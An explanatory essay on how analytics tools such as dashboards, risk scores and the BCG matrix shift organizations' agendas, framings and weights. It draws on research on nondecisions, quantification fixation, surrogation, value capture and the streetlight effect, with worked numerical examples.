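# How Analytics Tools Change the Questions Organizations Ask

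## What does it mean for a tool to change the question?

An analytics tool is any system that turns data into numbers, charts, scores or recommendations for people who have to decide something. A dashboard, for example, is a regularly updated display of chosen metrics, which are numbers that stand for things an organization cares about. A risk score is a statistical estimate, shown to an official before a decision, of how likely a person or case is to have a bad outcome. Forecasts, planning charts and ranking models are also analytics tools. Organizations buy these tools to answer questions they already have. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Ethics of Wielding an Analytical Hammer* lists typical questions, such as which customers are unlikely to renew their contracts and which machine part will probably break next.

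The view behind such purchases is so natural that buyers rarely state it: people set the question, and the tool improves the answer. On this view, a risk score gives a judge a better estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date and leaves the rest of the decision to her. Green and Chen (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that policymakers defend risk scores in these terms, arguing that the algorithm improves the official's prediction, the official keeps discretion, and better decisions follow.

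In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a version of this view. A worker improves a product in rounds. In each round, the worker spots something worth improving with probability γ, and the process stops the first time the worker finds nothing. Each improvement is worth M, net of the effort it takes, so the expected value of the process is V = γM / (1 − γ). A tool such as design software raises M, because the worker gets more for less effort, but it doesn't change γ, which they call opportunity judgment.

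A few invented numbers show how much the result depends on that last step. With γ at 0.8 and M at 1, V is 4. If the tool raises M to 1.5, V rises to 6. But if working with the tool also made people a little worse at noticing what needs improving, and γ fell to 0.7, V would be 3.5, which is lower than without the tool. If γ rose to 0.9 instead, V would be 13.5. Whether γ stays fixed in practice is an empirical question. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they hold it fixed, and their general model allows for generative AI that supplies some judgment.

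### Five parts of a decision

The usual view is easier to examine once one has taken a decision apart:

1. The agenda: the set of problems an organization is actively working on or deciding about.
2. The framing: how people state a problem, including its goal and its limits.
3. The options that people consider. Framing in a broad sense covers these too, but an option can vanish while the stated goal stays the same, so they deserve a line of their own.
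4. The weights: how much one consideration counts against the others.
5. The estimates: the facts and forecasts that go in.

On the usual view, a tool touches only the estimates.

Decision analysts use a similar breakdown. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six elements: a frame, alternatives, information, values and tradeoffs, reasoning, and commitment to action. The US Geological Survey's guidance on participatory modeling and structured decision making, written for natural resource managers, runs from defining the problem through objectives, alternatives, consequences and tradeoffs to carrying out the decision. Both lists start with a problem that has already been picked, and neither covers how it was picked over others, which is why the agenda needs to be added.

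When people request a tool, they have often already framed the problem. Paulina Abramowicz describes a typical meeting in *Before the Model* (2026), written for INFORMS, a professional society of analysts. A marketing executive asks for a dashboard of customer engagement, and a product leader wants a model that predicts which customers will leave. Nobody has said what decision either tool is for, and that affects even the technical work. Marketing might use the predictions to withhold offers from customers likely to leave, while customer service might use them to decide whom to call. Abramowicz notes that these interventions need different models and different measures of success. A team that builds the model before agreeing on its use has therefore settled part of the framing without discussing it.

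### Projects A, B and C

Suppose a city agency can fund one project and cares about speed and public trust. Staff score projects A and B out of ten on each.

| Project | Speed | Trust | Total, equal weights | Total, equal weights, A's speed corrected to 9.5 | Total, original scores, speed weighted 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |

With equal weights, B wins, 6 to 5.5. Staff then use an analytics tool and find that they underrated A's speed, which should have been 9.5. The corrected score makes A the winner, 6.25 to 6. The usual view is right about this case, because the agency is still asking which project does best when speed and trust count equally, and it now has a better answer.

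Suppose instead that the scores stay the same but the weight on speed drifts from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps because everyone looks at a chart on Monday morning that shows speed but not trust. A wins again, 6.5 to 5.6, although nobody has learned anything new about either project. The agency has found out which project does best when speed counts more than twice as much as trust, which is a different question that no one there asked.

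The drift need not be that large. B leads by four points on trust and A leads by three on speed, so A overtakes B once three times the weight on speed exceeds four times the weight on trust, which happens when the weight on speed passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A move from 0.50 to 0.58 is enough, and probably no one in a meeting would notice it. Analysts who use explicit weights know this danger. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, in which experts and decision makers set each weight by considering both how important the criterion is and how big the gap is between the best and worst options on it. They then vary the weights to see whether the winner changes. An agency that did this for A and B would see that a small change in the weights reverses its choice. But the check works only if someone has written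 the weights down, and most organizations haven't.

Project C is missing from the table because the agency has no data for it, so nobody compares it with anything. It might have scored 7 on both counts, which would beat A and B on the original scores whether speed is weighted 0.5 or 0.7. Improving the estimates for A and B or thinking carefully about the weights would not add C to the comparison. Abramowicz gives a commercial example in which a company builds an engagement dashboard because it has good records of what visitors click on, while a pricing question that would need data from elsewhere goes unexamined.

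### Agenda-setting as power

Political scientists were arguing about missing options long before dashboards existed. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and measured people's influence by their success in getting policies adopted or blocking those of others. By that measure, he found power spread among several competing groups.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that Dahl was looking at only one face of power. A person or group can also exercise power by sustaining values and rules of procedure that keep awkward issues from coming up. They observed that when this works best, there is no decision for a researcher to study. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named the practice "nondecision-making" and described it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues. The more general term is agenda-setting,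 which means deciding which problems get onto the agenda and which stay off it.

Bachrach and Baratz discuss a citizens' commission in New Haven that never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz thought it could just as plausibly mean that the commission was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would object to. Which of them was right cannot be determined from the record of votes.

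The same puzzle comes up with metrics. If a company's finance dashboard has never led anyone to reject a proposal, it may be irrelevant, or managers may have learned to bring only the proposals that will look good on it. Counting how often people followed or overrode the dashboard would not reveal the second possibility.

This may not count as power under Bachrach and Baratz's strict definition, on which one party has power over another only if their values conflict, the second party complies, and it complies out of fear of losing something it values more. A dashboard has no values and threatens nobody, so it can't have power in this sense. A manager who chooses its metrics and reviews staff against them may well have it, as may a vendor or head office that staff have reason to fear. In other cases, nobody has such power. *Two Faces of Power* does allow for people who dominate without being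 conscious of it, because no one has ever seriously challenged their position, but there must still be someone who dominates.

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam objected that the concept of a nondecision was suggestive but confused, and had never become a useful analytic tool. The objection has some force here, because problems can stay off agendas when nobody thought of them, they cost too much, or they were not very important. An empty space on a dashboard is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't prove that someone is in control.

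### The error of the third kind

Statisticians have described a related failure. Their students learn early about two errors, roughly, seeing an effect that is not there and missing one that is. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, giving the right answer to the wrong problem, though he admitted that this definition was "almost ludicrous."

His first case shows how easily this happens. An engineer working on corrosion brought a busy statistician nineteen numbers, running from 25.6 down to 0.7, and described them as a sample of particle sizes. His method could not detect anything smaller than 0.7, and he wanted to know how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, a sensible choice for a sample missing its smallest values, and both men were satisfied.

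But the numbers were not a sample. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and calculated, at successive times, the percentage larger than a certain diameter. The timing determined the diameters, and only the percentages varied by chance. The problem required a different method, and the missing small particles hardly mattered. Kimball attributed most such errors to poor communication. The person with the problem describes it too briefly, and the consultant, who has a familiar method available, does not ask questions.

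The engineer found the mistake because the method failed on the bad question. When he began the calculation, he got a value far outside the range of a table in the reprint, so he reluctantly went back. Software that returned a figure for any input would have left the error undetected.

Later writers applied the idea from consulting to management. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined it as the probability of having solved a problem other than the one that needed solving. *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* locates the error beneath tools that seem "determinate and sophisticated". Tukey, in *The Future of Data Analysis*, had already given a reason why good tools and wrong problems go together. He preferred an approximate answer to the right question, which is often vague, to an exact answer to the wrong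 one, which "can always be made precise". An analytics tool can run only on a precise question, so when the real question is vague, somebody has to replace it with a more precise one, which may or may not be close enough.

Kimball's idea is harder to apply to the city agency. His engineer could see what the right problem was as soon as someone explained it. The agency cannot determine by measurement that speed should weigh 0.5, and reasonable people on its board may disagree about the weight. Calling the drift to 0.7 an error therefore requires some standard other than the facts about A and B.

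A changed question can also be a better one. Baseball clubs found a better question when they stopped relying on batting average and began asking how often a batter reaches base. If the agency had been ignoring trust entirely, a survey that showed the board trust scores would lead the board to give trust some weight, and most people would call that an improvement.

### Four tests

A change in outcome alone is poor evidence that a tool has changed the question, and even when the question has changed, that isn't necessarily a problem. Four tests help to distinguish these cases.

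One test of whether a tool changed the question is whether it changed what people paid attention to or how much weight they gave it, and not only their estimates. The outcome can't show this in the agency's case, because A wins whether the tool corrected a score or shifted a weight. Green and Chen make this criticism of earlier studies of simulated sentencing, which compared decisions with and without a risk score. They designed their own experiment to separate people's estimates of risk from the weight people gave it. Where only the estimates changed, the usual view is correct.

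Organizations often buy a tool because their priorities are already shifting, so the tool may not be the cause of changes that follow. Suppose a new director who cares about speed commissions a speed dashboard, and a year later the agency is choosing faster projects. The director may have caused the whole change. The best test would be to assign the tool at random. If that isn't possible, researchers can look at similar offices that never got the tool, or at the same office before it had the tool and after it stopped using it.

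An organization may change its question deliberately or without anyone deciding to. A city council may debate how much speed should count, vote to give it a weight of 0.7, and order a tool that reflects the vote. In that case, the people with authority to change the question did so in the open. If speed instead gains the same priority because people keep looking at a Monday chart, nobody gets a chance to object.

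Another test is whether those responsible would endorse the change once they saw what had dropped out. This test can settle what the facts about A and B could not. It resembles what Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues call "reflective equilibrium", meaning what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the information available at the time. They think algorithms can help people get closer to it by acting as partners in thought. A tool that improves the question can therefore pass the test, even if nobody planned that effect.

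It is also the hardest of the four to apply. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can go deeper than decisions and agendas. Salt Lake Community College's *The Nature of Political Power* summarizes this as the shaping of preferences, where people may accept an arrangement because it has shaped what they want. An agency that has looked at speed charts for ten years may sincerely endorse a weight of 0.7, so asking its managers whether they are satisfied would tell us very little. We would learn more by showing them project C with the trust scores they stopped collecting, and by also asking some people who never used the charts. Even then, the charts may have influenced the managers' answer.

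## Why does putting a number on something change how much it counts?

In the city agency's case, the weight on speed drifted because people kept looking at a chart that showed speed but not trust. Psychologists can test whether real people behave this way by giving everyone the same facts about the same options and changing only which facts appear as numbers. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 such experiments with about 23,000 participants, and recorded the design and analysis of each before collecting data.

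In 20 of the 21 experiments, people shifted towards whichever option was better on the attribute given as a number; the remaining experiment tested a rival explanation. Chang and colleagues call the shift quantification fixation, which means giving a consideration more weight because it is expressed as a number. The result was not obvious in advance, because earlier research had found that a story about one victim moves people more than statistics about thousands, and that many people find numbers hard to use.

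### Promoting a software engineer

In one experiment, 2,000 people recruited online imagined they were managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. For Engineer B, the likelihoods were 80% and 90%. Everyone chose between the same two engineers, but some participants saw one or both attributes in words, such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%. The instructions gave the exact percentage each phrase stood for.

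When advancement and retention appeared in the same format, about three in ten people promoted A (27.9% with numbers and 32.7% with words, a difference that was not statistically significant). A's share rose to 44.2% when only advancement appeared as a number, and fell to 21.8% when only retention did.

Chang and colleagues assigned people to these versions at random, so the gap of 22 percentage points means that at least 22 people in 100 would have promoted a different engineer if the other attribute had been the numerical one. The options and the estimates were the same throughout, so only the weights can have changed. The usual view of analytics tools leaves out this change in weights.

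The same thing happened in other choices. The table gives Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Choice | Participants | Option counted | Chosen when its better attribute was the number | Chosen when its worse attribute was the number | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.379 |
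| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.355 |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.377 |
| Worker for a quiz | 1,000 | Better math score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.245 |
| Charity | 602 | Better finance score | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.623 |

The last two choices had real consequences. The charity experiment used a nationally representative US sample, and the researchers gave a dollar to whichever charity each person picked. In the quiz experiment, participants hired an online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores on a math game and on a game about judging angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The math score better predicted trivia performance. People who saw it as a number earned 28 cents on average, compared with 26 cents for those who saw the angles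 score as a number. Showing an attribute as a number can therefore improve a decision when that attribute deserves more weight.

There is less evidence from outside surveys and laboratories. Chang and colleagues advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram to decide which of two charities would get $1,000. They hoped for 1,000 voters and got 236. The shift was about as large as in the other studies, 48.3% against 35.6%, but with so few voters it fell just short of statistical significance.

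### Easier to compare

Chang and colleagues think that much of the effect comes from comparison fluency, the ease with which people can judge the difference between two values. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but seeing how far "almost certain" is from "a very good chance" takes an extra step, even with the translation on the screen. When people choose, they give more weight to differences they can see easily.

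If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. In one experiment, 2,000 people chose between two proposals for a neighborhood park, one that benefited the community more and one that was more efficient. One attribute appeared as a number and the other as a bar graph. Some people saw easy numbers, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92.

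With the easy numbers, 84.1% of participants chose the more beneficial park when benefit was the numerical attribute, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the preference shifted slightly towards the attribute shown in the bar graph. Chang and colleagues describe this as a weakening of quantification fixation, but it looks more like a small reversal. Both readings support their explanation, because a bar is easier to compare than a fraction like 51/68. The result also suggests that a clear chart could have much the same effect as a number, which matters for dashboards because they show most things as charts.

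The shift was also larger among people in the national sample who said they were at ease with numbers than among those who disliked them. Scores on a short test of numerical ability were not reliably related to the size of the shift, so training people in arithmetic might do little to prevent it. However, the researchers measured comfort with numbers but did not vary it, so something else about these people may explain the pattern.

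People might also give a number more weight because they take it as a hint that somebody thinks the attribute is important. Chang and colleagues tested this with a choice between two restaurants, one cheaper and the other closer. People's choices depended strongly on which attribute was given as a number, but their stated priorities did not. When the researchers asked a separate group which attribute was more important, 72.4% said cost when cost was given as a number, and 76.4% said cost when travel time was. An agency that surveyed its managers about their priorities could therefore miss a change in how they weigh attributes when making decisions.

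### The BCG matrix

The participants in these experiments had no instructions about which attribute to prioritize. J. Scott Armstrong and Roderick Brodie, by contrast, gave people a single explicit goal, then gave some of them a planning chart that didn't include that goal.

The chart was the Boston Consulting Group's growth-share matrix, or BCG matrix. It sorts a company's products by how fast their market is growing and how large their market share is relative to competitors. A "star" has a high share of a fast-growing market, a "cash cow" a high share of a slow-growing one, a "question mark" a low share of a fast-growing one, and a "dog" a low share of a slow-growing one. The usual advice is to use money from cash cows to invest in stars, and to get rid of dogs. BCG Henderson Institute's *BCG Classics Revisited The Growth Share Matrix* (2014) cites estimates that about half of the Fortune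 500 used the matrix, or something based on it, in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

*Effects of Portfolio Planning Methods on Decision Making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) reports an experiment with 1,015 undergraduates, MBA students and middle managers in six countries. Participants read that their company aimed "to maximize profits" and that they could fund one of two projects. One was a $1.5 million invention that would cut the cost of making a product called Digits by about $500,000 a year for ten years. The other, a $1.8 million advertising campaign for a product called Sunbars, would bring in $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight.

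Sunbars returns $1.5 million in total, less than it costs, while Digits returns $5 million. At the 12% discount rate that Armstrong and Brodie gave some participants, the returns are worth about $2.8 million today for Digits and $1 million for Sunbars. But Digits counts as a "dog" because it has a fifth of its leading competitor's share in a market that is not growing, while Sunbars counts as a "star".

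Of the people who got only the case, 44.7% chose Sunbars, compared with 63.5% of those who also got a textbook description of the BCG matrix. A description of net present value, the standard way of comparing investments by their discounted returns, lowered the figure only to 37.1%.

Armstrong and Brodie also used people's notes and explanations to infer which methods they had actually used. Of those who used the matrix, 87% chose the losing project, compared with 15% of those who calculated profits. But people chose their own method, and some who already favored Sunbars may have used the matrix because it supported that choice. This makes the 87% weaker evidence than the 63.5%. The best estimate of the matrix's effect is the difference between the randomly assigned groups, about 19 percentage points.

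The matrix did this by changing the question. The top of the page asked which investment would earn more, but the matrix has no axis for the return on an investment, so a person who relies on it ends up asking which product has the stronger market position. Sunbars is the correct answer to that second question. This is what Kimball called an error of the third kind, giving the right answer to the wrong problem.

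Armstrong and Brodie suggest that people followed the labels over the profits because labels such as "star" and "dog" work as mental accounts, marking some products for funding and others for none. Quantification fixation doesn't explain the result, because the profits were in dollars and the labels were words. Ease of use doesn't fully explain it either. When Armstrong and Brodie gave another group a simple rule, that a project should pay for itself within five years, it improved decisions less than the matrix worsened them. They suspect that the matrix makes an existing belief, that one should stick with one's winners, seem respectable. Many people in the control group gave that reason without having seen the matrix.

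Participants may also have used the matrix because a teacher had given it to them. To check this, Armstrong and Brodie gave 40 middle managers both the matrix and a better method, based on profit. Sixty percent still chose Sunbars, almost the same as the 62% among managers who got only the matrix.

### Wensley's criticism

Armstrong (1996) recalls in *Management Folklore and Management Science* that publishing the paper took three years and involved four journals and 14 referees, one of whom called the task unfair to the matrix. The journal that accepted it also printed a critical comment by one of the reviewers, the marketing scholar Robin Wensley, who had himself argued in 1981 that the matrix lacked internal consistency.

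In their rejoinder, *Portfolio Planning Methods*, Armstrong and Brodie (1994) reduce his comment to three points and agree with all of them: that management techniques deserve empirical tests, that managers probably misuse portfolio methods, and that the experiment was flawed.

The concession about misuse matters because Bruce Henderson, who developed the matrix, presented it as a way to balance cash flows across a whole set of products, not to choose between two projects with reliable ten-year forecasts. A critic could say the experiment shows only that people will use a tool for the wrong job when someone hands it to them. That result is still useful because people in organizations also misuse tools they are given.

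The study's most serious flaw is that it gave the matrix no chance to help. Armstrong and Brodie built a case in which the matrix pointed to the wrong answer, and they acknowledge that they could not devise one in which it would lead to a better decision. In a real company without a matrix, a powerful manager may keep funding a dying division, and using one might prevent that. Their advice to avoid matrix methods "under all circumstances" therefore goes well beyond their evidence.

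*The Product Portfolio and Man's Best Friend*, a study of industrial-product businesses, gives partial evidence of how often the BCG matrix conflicts with profit. Businesses in the matrix's four cells differed in how much cash they produced or consumed, much as BCG had said. But the average dog generated cash, so a manager who assumed every dog consumed cash would often have been wrong.

Spanier's doctoral thesis, *Competence and incompetence training, impact on executive decision-making capability*, later confirmed the basic result. In its experiments with 541 trainee executives and experienced practitioners in North America and New Zealand, decisions were generally as poor as those found earlier.

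### Surrogation

The matrix led participants to neglect a goal they could have measured directly. Many goals cannot be measured directly. A retailer that wants loyal customers, for example, uses a survey score to represent loyalty. Surrogation is treating a metric as if it were the goal it was meant to represent.

Suppose the retailer can either fix its returns process or remind happy customers to fill in the survey. The reminders will raise the score more, though fixing returns will do more for loyalty. A manager who chooses the reminders may be surrogating. But if her bonus depends on the score, she may know that the reminders do nothing for loyalty and choose them for the money. The two cases look the same in the company's records but need different remedies, because the manager who wants the bonus still knows that the company's question was about loyalty.

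In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler predicted that managers would surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the strategy itself, most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less when it depended on several. They drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's idea of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. Two experiments supported the prediction. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes conflict, and a manager who sees this has to think about what they are all supposed to measure.

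Tying pay to a measure makes surrogation worse, but it isn't necessary. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough, even when nobody's pay depended on it. This helps to rule out the explanation that managers surrogate only to earn a bonus. It also means that a company cannot assume a dashboard is harmless because it has no targets or bonuses attached.

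The same three researchers then studied whether involving managers in strategy would reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement* (2013), they found that managers who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect. Inviting managers to discuss strategy may therefore do little to prevent surrogation if the company then announces a strategy with a scorecard attached.

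### Value capture

If someone reminded the surrogating manager that the survey was supposed to measure loyalty, she would probably agree. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned with people who would no longer see the point of the reminder. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes how people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enter a setting, often an institution, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number. The simplified version then takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count for its own sake.

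One of Nguyen's main examples comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after a magazine began to rank them. The schools had different missions, so applicants choosing between them had to think about what kind of legal education they wanted. Once there was a single ranking, many applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen argues that an institution's metric leaves out whatever varies between people and places because it has to work for many of them, and that people who adopt it unchanged stop fitting their values to their own lives.

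The best objection is that nearly all values come from outside. People get them from parents, teachers, religions and professions, mostly as a normal part of growing up. A simple standard can also be better than a subtle one. A surgeon with a rich and flattering idea of her own excellence may start to care about her infection rate, and her patients will be better off. People also make bad choices without a metric. In Armstrong and Brodie's control group, nearly half chose the losing project even though they had no chart to mislead them.

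Nguyen could answer that the surgeon still cares about the infection rate for her patients' sake. She would drop it if she found it made her turn away the sickest people, while a surgeon whose values had been captured would not. This seems right, but it makes value capture hard to detect. A researcher would have to find a case where the metric and the value conflict, and know what the person valued before the metric was introduced. Nguyen relies on examples and case studies, which make it credible that value capture happens but don't show how common it is.

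### From experiments to organizations

Participants in the choice experiments could choose only from the options they were given. They couldn't ask for a third engineer or suggest spending the money on something other than Digits or Sunbars. These studies are therefore good evidence about weights and framing, but they can't show whether tools keep problems like project C off the agenda.

The participants also decided alone, once, and usually within minutes. A company makes similar decisions year after year and sees some of the results. If it backs a star and loses money, the loss will appear in its accounts, and someone in finance may object before it backs another. But if the company also uses the same chart to judge its results, it may count the decision as a success because it gained market share. Either is possible, so a shift of 20 points in a survey can't reliably predict what a company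 will do over ten years. The size of the shift also depends on the options, since changing the weights makes no difference when one option is better on every criterion.

Armstrong knew of two studies of real firms, and both found that firms using portfolio matrices were less profitable than firms that did not. He and Brodie noted that firms in the earlier study may have turned to the matrix because they were already in trouble. Even so, *Management Science What Does It Have to Do with Management or Science* (1998) states that using these matrices causes firms to make less profitable decisions. It cites the 1994 experiment, in which the participants were individuals and the company was fictitious.

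Organizations can also change their tools, whereas Armstrong and Brodie's participants had half an hour and could not redraw the chart. *Not dead yet* (2017) traces the BCG matrix's rise, fall and long survival, and credits consultants, business schools and the business media with much of the rise. BCG itself now says that market share is no longer a strong predictor of performance and that the matrix needs a different horizontal axis.

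## Do data draw organizations towards what is already visible?

The city agency never compared project C with anything, because it had no data on C. Its mistake resembles the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data already exist instead of where the best answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in a dark alley but searches for them under a streetlamp across the street, because the light is better there. Columbia Business School applies the joke to companies' marketing data, and quotes its professor Oded Netzer, who warns that new data are not in themselves a strategy for growth.

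The man in the joke is foolish because he knows he lost his keys somewhere else. An organization usually doesn't know where its best answer is, and looking beyond its existing data costs money, so relying on that data may be sensible. But a group of sensible people can still search too little, as a small example shows.

### Five projects

Suppose a company has five teams, and each must pick one of five projects every round. One project is worth 100 a round to any team that works on it, one is worth 60, and three are worth 10. The teams know these values but not which project has which. After each round they see what the others found, and any number of teams can work on the same project without making it less valuable. The company judges each team on its own results.

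An analytics tool now shows which project is worth 60. The other four are worth 32.5 on average, so a team that tries one of them gives up an average of 27.5 in the first round. It has a one in four chance of finding the project worth 100, which is 40 more than the known one, so the expected gain from searching is 10 in each later round. With two later rounds, the expected gain is 20, which is less than 27.5. If the other teams choose the known project, no team can expect to gain by searching alone.

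The company would gain, because all five teams could copy the find. One team's search has an expected benefit to the company of 100 over the two later rounds, for the same cost of 27.5. The table gives the expected total for all five teams, depending on what they know at the start.

| Known at the start | First round | Two later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 | 1,000 | 1,190 |
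| Which project is worth 60 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| One of the projects worth 10 | 225 | 1,000 | 1,225 |
| Which project is worth 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

When the teams know nothing, all five projects look equally good, so each team can try a different one without passing up a project that looks better, and by the second round everybody knows which one is worth 100. If the teams instead learn at the start which project is worth 60, the company ends up 290 worse off than if they had known nothing, even though the information is accurate. The information would look helpful at first, because the teams earn 300 in the first round instead of 190.

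The loss comes from free-riding, not from the information itself. Free-riding means leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone. If four teams tried the unknown projects while the fifth took the 60, they would earn 1,190, the same as without data. The loss also depends on how far ahead teams look. With three later rounds, a team could expect to gain 30 from a search that costs 27.5, so it would search for its own benefit.

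### Looking for diamonds

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) presents a more general version of this argument. Its model has two periods, and each project's value is drawn independently, so there may be several excellent projects or none. In one example, a project is worth 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. For five people and five projects, the model's formulas give an expected group total of about 73 without data, and 60 when everyone knows about a project worth 6. The chance that anybody finds a project worth 15 falls from 67% to zero.

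Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the model on 180 people, most of them students, in an online experiment run from Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of holding a ruby, and a 20% chance of holding a diamond, the most valuable. Players chose in turn, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. Any number of players could collect the full value of the same gem. In some rounds they knew from the start what one of the mountains contained. The main part of the experiment had 120 players and 480 rounds.

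| Gem shown at the start | Rounds | Hidden mountains tried | Diamond found, if there was one | Earnings, as share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| Topaz | 80 | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Ruby | 160 | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Diamond | 80 | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that showing groups a ruby cut their earnings by about 5% and their chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. As in the example of the five teams, the ruby raised earnings in the first period and lowered them by more in the second. A manager who evaluated the data after the first period would have concluded that the data had raised earnings.

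The players still searched more than the theory predicted. Once a ruby was on show, players who cared only about expected earnings would not have tried any hidden mountains, yet groups tried nearly half of them. Attitudes to risk explain some of the variation, as more cautious players were more likely to take the ruby straight away.

Hoelzemann and colleagues attribute the drop in discoveries to free-riding, and the payoffs do create that incentive. When the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, a player who tried a hidden mountain instead of the ruby gave up 2 on average in the first period and could expect to gain 1 in the second. The other four players could also each expect to gain 1 from that search, but the searcher received none of their gains.

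In additional rounds, the researchers limited how many players could earn anything from the same mountain. With a limit of three, showing a ruby reduced search by about 20 percentage points instead of 39, and it no longer had a clear effect on earnings. With a limit of one, the effect on search disappeared. This shows that competition spreads people out, but it doesn't isolate free-riding, because when only some players can be paid for the ruby, the others have to go elsewhere whatever their motives. Paying each player a fifth of the group's total would have tested free-riding more directly. Searching would then have been in everyone's own interest, so if people had still crowded around the ruby, free-riding could not have been the reason.

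### Genes and diseases

Scientists looking for the genetic causes of a disease have more than 19,000 genes to choose from, and they can read each other's results. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that lead and didn't identify the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced no lead as promising. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

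Two cases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases using DisGeNET, a database that scores the published evidence linking each gene to each disease. They counted a score in the top tenth as a breakthrough and one between the 60th and 90th percentiles as a medium-value find. For each disease, they identified the highest-scoring gene that scientists had found before 2000, then looked at what had happened by 2019.

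In their headline result, diseases with promising but suboptimal early evidence were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases whose early leads were all poor. The size of the gap varies with the sample. Across all the diseases in the main comparison, it was about 11 points, and the breakthrough came 1.7 years later on average. The gap was about 17 points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists, but there was no clear difference among the quarter with the most, which fits the idea that competition weakens the effect.

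These diseases may also differ in other ways. For some, a medium-value gene may be the best early find because no better gene exists. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the supposed cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Theirs was based on whether human genes have a counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study. Scientists published on genes with a counterpart 2.6 years earlier on average. For some diseases, many of these genes happen to be of medium value, so scientists are likely to come across a medium-value gene early because it is cheaper to study, not because of anything about the disease. Among candidate genes with a mouse counterpart, 7 out of 27 were of medium value for Tangier disease, compared with 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

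With this method, the estimated effect rises to 60 percentage points, but that figure is not comparable with the others because its comparison group includes diseases for which scientists had already made a breakthrough before 2000. Much of the gap therefore results from how the group was defined. The instrument is also open to doubt. If a larger share of a disease's convenient genes are of medium value, a smaller share may be of high value, which could make breakthroughs rarer even if researchers had not been distracted. The scores also depend partly on how many sources support a link, so a gene can score higher because more people have studied it.

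More persuasive evidence comes from following the same diseases over time. After scientists found a first medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes they explored each year fell by about 24% of the average, and it had not been falling before. Among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, and so certainly had a better gene to find, the breakthrough took longer when scientists had found a medium-value gene early. Promising early data probably narrowed the search, but it is uncertain how many breakthroughs this delayed.

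### When data help a search

Data on the best option help, as they did for the players who saw a diamond. Data on a bad option do little harm and can help a little by ruling that option out. Data cause problems when they reveal an option that is good enough to settle for but is not the best.

Even then, settling may be right. If the best of the five projects were worth 70 instead of 100, a team that searched would lose 35 in the first round, and each team's expected gain would be only 2.5 in each later round. Over two later rounds, the five teams together would gain 25, which is less than the initial loss. An outsider who saw all five teams working on the same well-documented project couldn't tell whether they were making a mistake without knowing what the alternatives might be worth.

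How much of the search area the data cover also matters. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend data that cover all of it, such as the Human Genome Project and the Landsat satellite images. Complete data do not favor the places people have already explored. The researchers also raise the concern that AI trained on uneven records of past research may favor well-studied areas.

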